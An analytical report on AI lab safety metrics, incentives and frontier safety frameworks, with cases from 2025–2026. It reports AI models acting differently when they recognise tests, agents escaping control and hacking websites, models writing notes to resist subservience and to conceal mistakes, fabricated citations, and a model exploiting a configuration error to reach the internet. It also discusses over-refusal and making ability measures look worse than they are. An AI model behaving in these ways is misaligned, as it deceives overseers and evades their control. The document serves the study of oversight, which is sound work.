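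Refineries and reactors also have decades of records from many similar plants. The United States has more than 90 power reactors, which together accumulate 299 reactor-years of operation in little more than three years. There are only a few leading AI labs, and each replaces its models within months, so a clean record for an old model is weak evidence about a new one. Unlike corrosion in a pipe, a model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

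Every American nuclear plant has government inspectors permanently on site, but no AI lab is known to have them. Inspectors can miss serious problems, as they did at the Davis-Besse plant, but without them a regulator has to rely on figures from the company it is checking.

AI labs have one advantage over refineries, which can't blow up a tower repeatedly to find out which alarms fail. A lab can put a model through thousands of simulated emergencies without hurting anyone and record everything the model does. It could therefore collect far more near misses in a month than a refinery does in years, as long as the simulations are realistic enough for the model's failures to indicate how it would behave in a real emergency.

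## What an AI lab could count as safety, and how each count can be gamed

A lab that runs thousands of simulated emergencies still has to turn the results into a number before they can affect anyone's bonus. The table lists seven candidate metrics, the easiest way to fake each one, and what would make faking it harder. An over-refusal is a refusal to answer a harmless request.

| Measure | How the lab computes it | What it shows | Cheapest way to fake it | What makes faking costly |
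|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test score | Share of test cases the model handles acceptably | Behaviour in situations someone thought to test | Train the model on similar cases | Secret cases, replaced for each model |
| Harmful-answer and over-refusal rates | Share of dangerous requests answered, and of harmless ones refused | Whether the model is cautious about the right things | Loosen the grading | Regrading old answers by the new rules |
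| Incidents and near misses | Number of confirmed cases | Failures that the tests missed | Stop looking, or merge several cases into one | Planting fake cases to see how many staff find |
| Repair time | Days from finding a flaw to a tested fix | How fast the lab acts on bad news | Fix easy flaws and leave hard ones open | Counting the days that unfixed flaws stay open |
| Share of computing power or staff | Safety's part of the total | How much the lab will spend | Relabel other work as safety | A fixed definition, checked against usage logs |
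| Promised safety work | Share of promises met on time | Whether the lab keeps its word | Promise less, or promise vaguely | A public list with every change explained |
| Outside grades | Average of reviewers' marks | How the lab looks to informed outsiders | Publish more documents | Letting reviewers inspect the work itself |

These measures can mislead even when staff are honest, because a team under pressure will usually settle an unclear case in its own favour.

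### Scores on safety tests

Safety tests are fast and let a lab compare two versions of a model on identical cases. People or another model can grade them. However, the score can improve without any work on safety.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues calculated a general ability score for dozens of models from standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely it correlated with the models' scores on safety tests. The correlation was strong for many safety tests, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A lab could therefore present a more capable model that it was going to build anyway as progress on safety. Some tests showed the opposite pattern. For example, more capable models looked more dangerous on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons.

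A safety test can be useful even if its scores rise with a model's general ability. A model that gives less false medical advice is safer, whatever the reason. But the growth part of a scorecard already rewards ability, so a safety bonus for the same improvement would pay people for what they would have done anyway. The lab could instead reward only the part of the safety score that ability doesn't explain. Suppose that among its past models, every 10-point gain in ability came with an 8-point gain in truthfulness. If a new model gains 10 points in ability and 9 in truthfulness, the lab would reward only the one extra point. That estimate would be rough, since a lab has few past models to base the trend on.

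Models can also score well because they recognise the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found evidence that believing they were in a test made models act covertly less often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

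Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40 per cent of the test cases, the lab will measure a misbehaviour rate of 3 per cent. If the next version recognises 80 per cent, the measured rate falls to 1 per cent, although the model behaves no better with real users. A team whose bonus depends on the measured rate would be rewarded for this drop, even though nobody cheated.

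Short tests can also miss some behaviour. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that some behaviour appears only after repeated interactions or conflicting instructions. OpenAI ran into something like this with an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. In limited internal use, the model showed unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's "existing deployment evaluations had not captured", according to a company statement quoted on Mowshowitz's site, thezvi.

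A lab can make its tests harder to game by keeping the cases secret from the people who train the model and by copying them from real tasks, which the model is less likely to recognise as tests. It can also compare the test score with the rate of bad behaviour in real use. If the model does much better in tests than with users, the lab should distrust the test.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

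The easiest way to stop a model from giving harmful answers is to make it refuse anything that looks risky, including a nurse's question about an overdose. A lab that counts harmful answers therefore needs to count over-refusals too, by asking the model harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. A team can't improve both rates just by making the model more or less cautious. Growth staff will watch the over-refusal rate even without a bonus for it, because customers complain about needless refusals.

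The team can still improve its figures by changing how it grades the answers. Suppose a lab examines 100,000 conversations, of which 100 contain a harmful answer. Its automated grader catches 90 of these but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, so it flags 1,089 in total. If engineers then halve the rate of false alarms, the total drops to about 590. The reported harm rate falls by 46 per cent, though the model hasn't changed. The engineers were right to improve the grader, but the lab should also run the improved grader on the old model's answers before it credits anyone with making the model safer.

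Some figures are more useful if nobody's pay depends on them. OpenAI uses AI graders to search past conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse, and then to check whether ChatGPT caused it. These conversations are roughly twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the company's rules for its models. OpenAI uses mood only to decide which conversations to examine, not as a goal. That is sensible because a model can improve people's mood by flattering them, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

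### Incidents and near misses

A lab can count incidents, in which a model did something harmful or unauthorised, and near misses, in which a safeguard or luck prevented the harm. Both can reveal dangers that no one had thought to test for, but the count depends heavily on what the lab looks for and what it chooses to report.

In July 2026, for example, OpenAI said that its agents had escaped its control and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had also made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, starting in mid-May. OpenAI had reportedly known for weeks. It said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that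 the agents had reached 12 more websites.

Leaving out similar cases keeps a list short, but repeated cases can be the most important, because they may mean that a fix has failed or that the problem is more widespread than the lab thought.

On September 16, OpenAI adopted a voluntary framework for deciding which cases to publish and by when. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The number of published cases rose in the autumn because OpenAI changed its disclosure policy,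 but someone who looked only at the publication dates would think that its models had become much worse.

What counts as one case is also unclear. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six reports. One covers 27 occasions on which a model in training left itself notes telling it not to be subservient to people. Another covers "many" notes in which a different model told itself to conceal mistakes. These are two cases if counted by report, but more than 27 if counted by occasion. A team with a target for incidents could meet it by combining reports.

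Comparing labs is even harder. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled mainly from public documents, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. It's more likely that Anthropic had described more of its incidents in enough detail to include than that its agents are seven times as dangerous. The compilers say they can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

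Counts by outsiders have a similar problem. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 cases of apparent scheming in more than 180,000 AI transcripts shared on X. The number rose 4.9-fold in six months, according to oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. Agents may have been misbehaving more often, but the rise could also have come from more people using agents or posting their strangest conversations.

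#### Why a low count is a bad target

The number of incidents a lab records is the number that happen multiplied by the share that staff find and report. Suppose a lab has 100 incidents one year and records 10 of them. The next year it improves its models and its monitoring, so it has only 60 incidents but records half of them. Its count triples to 30, although incidents have fallen by 40 per cent.

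A bonus for a low incident count would penalize this lab for its better monitoring. Its staff could regain the bonus by logging less of what agents do, which would also save them work. Hidden incidents could do more damage at a lab than hidden injuries do at a factory, because an injured worker knows about the injury. If nobody looks at an agent's logs, nobody may ever know what it did, and the next model may learn the same habit.

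A better approach is to reward the share of incidents that the lab finds. A separate team can estimate this share by planting realistic fake incidents in the logs. If the monitoring staff catch 60 of 100 fakes, they are probably catching about 60 per cent of real incidents too, so if they find 30 real incidents, the true total is around 50. That total will be too low if the fakes are easier to spot than real incidents. The lab can also track how often outsiders discover an incident before the lab finds or discloses it. DseWiki would count against OpenAI on that measure, and OpenAI couldn't improve its result by staying quiet.

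The records also need to be detailed enough to explain what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that existing reporting systems rely too much on public information, which leaves out an agent's written reasoning and its browser history. A lab has this information about its own models, so its internal count could be much more useful than anyone else's.

### Time from finding a flaw to fixing it

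Measuring repair time rewards people for dealing with problems rather than for having none. The lab records when someone confirms a flaw, when the team releases a fix, and when a new test shows that the fix works. The score is the median time from confirming the flaw to showing that the fix works.

But a median can hide the most dangerous flaw. Suppose a team has ten flaws to fix. It fixes nine small ones in two days each and has left a dangerous one open for 90 days. Its median repair time is two days. If the lab leaves unfixed flaws out of the figures, which is easy to do by accident, the average is also two days. If the lab instead counts the total days that serious flaws have been open, the score is 90 and rises each day until someone fixes the dangerous flaw.

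Staff can also delay the start of the clock by calling a flaw "under investigation", or stop it early by declaring a partial fix complete. PG&E's falsified records of late jobs are an extreme example. Someone outside the team should therefore set the severity and confirm the repair. If the same flaw returns, the original clock should resume.

The measure also leaves out how long a flaw existed before anyone found it. One of OpenAI's first six reports concerned models that invented a web source to satisfy a request for a citation. Forlini reports that this had happened several times, with the earliest known example in October 2025, eleven months before the report. The lab would need to record when a flaw first appeared as well as when staff confirmed it. Otherwise, a team that was slow to notice problems could still have an excellent repair time.

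### Computing power and staff

Safety results are hard to measure, so a lab can instead count the resources it puts into safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Nobody knew how to measure progress on that, so guaranteeing the team a share of computing power was a reasonable way to support the work.

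OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which was less generous than it sounded because labs' computing power was growing fast. If the company's total tripled every year, it would use 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units over the four years. A fifth of the first year's unit, used in each of the four years, comes to 0.8 units, or 2 per cent of the total. OpenAI also didn't specify how much the team would get in any given year, so it could be far behind schedule without clearly breaking its promise.

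Even so, the team seems to have received much less than OpenAI promised. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that it had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then broke up the team, less than a year after announcing it.

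OpenAI's pledge is only a weak argument against input measures in general, because the company published no regular figures and tied no one's pay to the pledge. Computing power is one of the easier things to count, since the lab's systems record which team uses which chips. A better pledge would have committed OpenAI to giving safety work a share of each quarter's computing power and reporting the result every quarter.

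It would also have needed a strict definition of safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways, but also makes it a better product. By counting such work as safety, a lab could double its reported safety share without changing the work it does.

Counting staff has the same problem. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). A count of safety staff based on team names would fall even if the same people kept doing the same work, and it would rise if the lab renamed a product team as a safety team. A board also can't judge the quality of the work from any input measure, including the 34,000 engineers that Microsoft cited in support of its security score.

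### Keeping safety promises

A lab can list the safety work it has promised, with dates, and score itself on the share it completes on time. OpenAI would get credit for its incident framework, which it promised in early September in response to the DseWiki case and published within two weeks.

The simplest way for a lab to keep a higher share of its promises is to make fewer. A lab that makes 20 promises and keeps 12 scores 60 per cent. If it drops the other eight the following year, it scores 100 per cent for the same work.

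The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. They did not necessarily make these changes to raise a score.

Most of these pledges appear in frontier safety frameworks, labs' published rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 of them. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development. A lab can almost never break a promise to consider something, so a bonus for keeping promises would encourage more of this language. California law may already encourage it, because the state can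 fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework.

Stelling and colleagues also point out that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a lab backing out of a promise. A lab could fix its list of promises at the start of the year, state what would count as finishing each one, and treat any promise it later drops as broken unless someone independent accepts the reason. Sometimes the reason will be good, such as when a team discovers a worse danger than the one it had promised to test for.

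### Grades from outsiders

An advantage of outside grades is that the lab doesn't grade itself. For the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator. Grades run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
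| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

These grades show large differences, such as the one between Anthropic and xAI, but they would be a poor basis for a bonus tied to a letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C because its score was 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If each reviewer's grade in each area counted equally, about three reviewers each raising one grade by a single step would have closed the gap.

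A company can also improve its grade without changing its models. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company took part in the index's own survey. The five companies that returned the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering a survey also takes much less work than making a model safe. If the six areas count equally, Google DeepMind could have nearly matched OpenAI just by raising its information-sharing grade from a B- to an A+.

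More openness would still be an improvement because it helps outsiders find problems. But reviewers can grade only what they know about. The index collected evidence until June 3 and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. OpenAI's agents had been editing DseWiki since mid-May, but the public didn't learn this until September.

Stelling and colleagues' scores have a related limit, since they measure what companies have promised in writing, not what they do. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices from all 12 frameworks would score 54 per cent, which is evidence that labs could promise more. A lab could raise its score by adding promises it didn't intend to keep, but that would hurt its record on keeping promises. A board that tracked both figures would therefore make either one harder to fake.

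### Perplexity as a limit on ability

In late 2026 the labs began to argue over a measure for deciding when to slow down. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He suggested common limits, based on "perplexity and other measurements", that labs would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

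Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity tend to be more capable.

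A limit on ability gives a lab a reason to make its model look worse than it is, whereas most scorecard measures reward making the product look better. Perplexity is easy to manipulate this way. Suppose engineers add a meaningless symbol to the model's vocabulary and train the model to always give it half of the probability. This halves the probability of each real token, so perplexity doubles from 8 to 16. The lab can later restore the original model by removing the symbol.

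Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an even simpler example, a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick. But a lab might have honest reasons to change how it splits text into tokens or what it trains the model to predict. Either change can affect perplexity, so it may be unclear whether the lab has cheated.

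Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One was that labs could game it. According to 凤凰网's account of his argument, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a lab could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model.

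Loss also covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

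| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models differ by 22 points in ability but have almost the same loss. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan's remaining objection was that limiting pretraining would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem applied to whole companies.

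The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki had listed progress outside pretraining among the proposal's weaknesses and never suggested using perplexity alone. Kaplan supports sharing the data, and would also measure how capable a finished model is, how well it evades monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues favour a perplexity limit despite its faults, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think labs could correct the rules as people found ways round them, and that a number is at least harder to game than a written argument that a model is safe.

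Kaplan's preference for testing finished models has another advantage. A lab that wants to stay under a limit will want a low ability score, but it will also want a high one to attract customers. If the same published score serves both purposes, a low score will lose the lab sales. This protection doesn't apply to models that a lab uses only internally, and those may matter most if AI starts to do much of the work of building its successors.

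## Weights, gates and delayed pay

A limit on perplexity would be a gate, but most scorecards use weights. A lab can reward opposite decisions with the same measures, depending on how it combines them.

### One launch under four rules

A product team scores 0.8 for growth and 0.9 for safety, each out of 1.0. Launching a new model would raise its growth score to 1.0 and cut its safety score to 0.4. The team's bonus is proportional to its combined score.

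| Rule | Score if the team waits | Score if it launches |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, 80% growth and 20% safety | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Growth multiplied by safety | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Growth score, but nothing if safety is below 0.7 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Growth score, phased in as safety rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |

Under the weighted average, launching adds 0.16 for growth and subtracts 0.10 for safety, a net gain of 0.06. Waiting would score higher only if safety had a weight of more than about 29 per cent.

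Multiplying the scores reverses the decision, but mostly because it gives growth and safety equal weight. The lab could keep the 80 and 20 per cent weights by raising growth to the power 0.8 and safety to the power 0.2 before multiplying them. Launching would then score higher than waiting again, at 0.833 against 0.819. Growth can also outweigh a bad safety result if the growth score has no ceiling. Under plain multiplication, a launch with a growth score of 1.9 would score 0.76 overall, which is higher than the score for waiting.

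Under the gate in the third row, no amount of growth makes up for a safety score of 0.4. However, raising measured safety from 0.69 to 0.70 earns the whole bonus, and raising it further to 0.90 adds nothing. A team just below the threshold therefore has a very strong reason to gain the last 0.01 however it can, while a team well above it can let safety fall to 0.70 without losing any of the bonus.

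The easiest way to find that point may be to rerun the test. If a model's true score is 0.65 and the test has a typical random error of 0.05, the model has about a 16 per cent chance of passing on a single attempt. Over three attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 41 per cent. The lab can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and using their average.

The last rule replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual increase. The team gets none of its growth score at a safety score of 0.6, half at 0.7 and all of it at 0.8, so a change of 0.01 in the safety score is worth at most about 5 per cent of the bonus. This suits bonuses, which a lab can pay in part, better than launches, although a lab can release a model to a few people first.

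### Frontier safety frameworks

The labs' frontier safety frameworks are gates on launches and sometimes on training. Each needs a trigger, someone to decide whether a model has reached it, and a launch or training run to block.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two capabilities, either of which is enough for a "Critical" rating in cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The first is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The second is devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

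The rating doesn't block a release if OpenAI judges that the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the equivalent judgement. So the people who decide whether to allow a release work for the company that loses money if they block it, and some own a large part of that company.

#### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pausing if a model was about to reach a new level of capability before the required safeguards were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces what happened to this commitment. The policy's first version had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". The second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous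 level of capability without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the stronger ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that are "not hard commitments", though Anthropic will publicly grade itself on them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify going ahead.

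Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. "Highly capable" roughly means able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies, so these gates may rarely delay a model.

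Its main argument for the change is that the danger depends on what all the labs do. If one careful lab stops and the others continue, the least careful lab sets the pace of development, and the lab that stopped can no longer do safety research on leading models.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a second argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher danger levels, it would have had to stop or slow down, at enormous cost. Karnofsky felt strong pressure within the company to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities, or that its safeguards would be ready in time. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but the pressure he describes is the same problem as the score of 0.69, on the scale of a whole company.

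Unclear evidence made the pressure worse. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections against misuse for biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. When the evidence allows either answer for that long, people can reach the one they want without lying.

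Making a model resist users who try to trick it into helping with weapons takes work from many teams with other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved its level of resistance without something very like the old policy. The results for computer security were less clear. The policy drew effort towards a few prominent measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, and perhaps away from many small, dull improvements. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this kind of shift.

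#### The critics' case

Williams and Freund objected that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause by a leading lab would have been a believable warning because the lab would have had to sacrifice something to give it. A Risk Report that describes a serious danger and then justifies the release will not cause the same alarm. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing anything useful in return, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Anthropic could at least have promised a minimum number of staff for the goals in its Roadmap.

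They ended up more positive than they began, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would break. That is a reasonable view of this promise, but Karnofsky's argument mainly counts against a gate whose only judge is the company that would lose by shutting it, and whose only penalty is drastic. An outside judge would feel less pressure to keep the gate open. So would an inside one if crossing the threshold meant a narrower release or closer monitoring instead of a halt that might last for years.

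It's also unclear how much the new goals affect Anthropic's decisions. In the terms of the example, the company has replaced a gate with a weight, and it hasn't published how large the weight is. Karnofsky expects that missing a goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews, but he accepts that this is a weaker incentive than the threat of having to stop training.

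A company that can redefine its own danger levels doesn't need to manipulate its safety metrics. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times between April and July 2026, and three of the revisions changed how it defines a danger level. The July version, 3.4, narrowed the level for AI that automates AI research. A model does not reach that level if AI tools are only keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. Anthropic says the level is meant to identify the start of rapid self-improvement, which is a sensible reason for the change. But a lab has more reason to notice that a definition is too broad when its models are getting close to meeting it.

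### Gates that cost a lab something in 2026

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe a policy like Anthropic's would make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own. By early September, two of those companies had stopped some of their training.

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents hacked Hugging Face. The company immediately stopped its leading models from working in research systems where they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until August 28. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reported that the company had moved resources towards safety.

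Meanwhile, OpenAI had applied its framework to its next model, Astra. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It started to monitor all use of Astra with tools and delayed parts of the model's development and release. On September 1 it confirmed the rating, its first at that level, and declared the safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The gate was in force for less than four weeks.

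OpenAI based its decision partly on tests it had run itself. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining one in twelve or so. In tests that tempted the models to break into surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none. If those results hold up in use, the delay produced a real improvement. But Astra might have recognised the tests, and OpenAI marked them while wanting to release the model.

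OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure in dollars or days. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That recurring cost may be better evidence of commitment than a short pause, because someone has to approve it in every budget.

Hacking by OpenAI's own agents, rather than a danger level in its framework, set off the two-week pause. Smaller pauses were also responses to model behavior. In July, OpenAI had suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks because of how it behaved, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research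 model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some of its advanced training out of concern over attacks by rogue agents. The pause came about six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The July version of its policy had said only that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the two it listed. So a lab may stop without a binding promise when something has visibly gone wrong. That is less reassuring for a danger whose first visible sign could be a catastrophe, and a two-week pause doesn't show that a lab would accept a two-year one.

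One of OpenAI's new rules is a better template for a gate. If monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Like Spotify's guardrails, this puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. It also makes stopping easier, because a team loses hours of work rather than a product.

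#### OpenAI's postponed IPO

On September 11, Sam Altman ruled out an IPO in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports him saying it would be an ill-advised moment to go public "given everything happening with safety". The decision put off a sale that could have valued the company at $1 trillion. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, calls his comment the first on-the-record confirmation.

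The delay is weak evidence that safety cost OpenAI money. *The New York Times* reported in June that the company was already leaning towards 2027, largely because SpaceX's shares had jumped after its IPO and then fallen quickly. Markets were still unsettled in September. Investors might also have paid less for OpenAI's shares just after its agents had hacked other companies, so waiting may have been good for shareholders too. No published rule required the delay, and OpenAI set no safety condition for ending it.

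### Deciding safety first

In the same interview, Altman defended OpenAI's complicated structure on the grounds that the company has to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". That structure includes a priority rule, which requires the people in charge to settle safety questions first and not trade safety against profit.

Taken literally, a rule that safety always comes before growth would stop almost every launch. If waiting scores 0.90 on safety and launching scores 0.89, the team must wait, however useful the new model would be. In a workable version, the team first rules out any option that isn't safe enough, then chooses among the rest based on growth. This resembles a gate, but it applies to the launch decision instead of someone's bonus.

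OpenAI accepted a rule of this kind in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the company is incorporated, and California, where it is based, agreed not to go to court to stop the change, in return for conditions. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can also order safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board.

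These terms are stronger than Anthropic's duty to balance shareholders' interests against other people's, because they exclude shareholders' interests from decisions about safety. They also come from public officials, so OpenAI can't drop them as easily as a voluntary policy. But someone has to decide what counts as a safety issue. The directors might treat the release of a dangerous model as one, but treat the release date, the growth target or the safety team's share of computing power as ordinary business. The mission is also open to interpretation, since a director can sincerely believe that people will benefit from getting a powerful model sooner.

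The rule binds directors but doesn't affect how anyone else is paid. A product head whose bonus is 70 per cent based on growth still gains from presenting a launch to the board as safe, and the directors can put safety first only if they hear about the danger. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its main accounts of the August pause and Astra's release, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the committee had any influence.

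### Deferral, malus and clawback

All the rules so far depend on what the lab knows when it pays the bonus, but the harm from a launch may appear years later. Banks have the same problem, because a risky loan earns fees at once and may not go bad until the banker has spent the bonus. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) studied two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. They found that between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales at Bear Stearns and about $1 billion at Lehman Brothers.

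After the financial crisis, regulators turned to three tools. Deferral means paying a bonus in instalments over several years. Malus means cancelling instalments that the bank has not yet paid, and clawback means recovering money it has already paid. Malus is much easier to apply because the bank doesn't have to recover money that the employee may have spent or paid in tax.

The UK's rules were among the strictest. They required large banks to defer at least 40 per cent of a senior employee's bonus, or 60 per cent if the bonus was £500,000 or more, and to pay at least half of the whole bonus in shares or similar instruments. Under the version that took effect in 2016, the most senior managers waited three years for the first deferred instalment and seven for the last. Banks had to be able to claw back bonuses for seven years after awarding them, or ten for senior managers if an investigation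 was still open.

The rules also required a bank to consider malus or clawback if an employee had misbehaved or made a serious error, or if the bank or the employee's unit had suffered a serious failure of risk management. A sharp fall in financial performance could trigger malus but not clawback. Lloyds had already used such a power in 2012, when it cut about £580,000 from the £1.45 million bonus it had awarded its former chief executive for 2010. By then the bank had set aside £3.2 billion to compensate customers it had wrongly sold insurance to.

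#### Evidence on risk-taking

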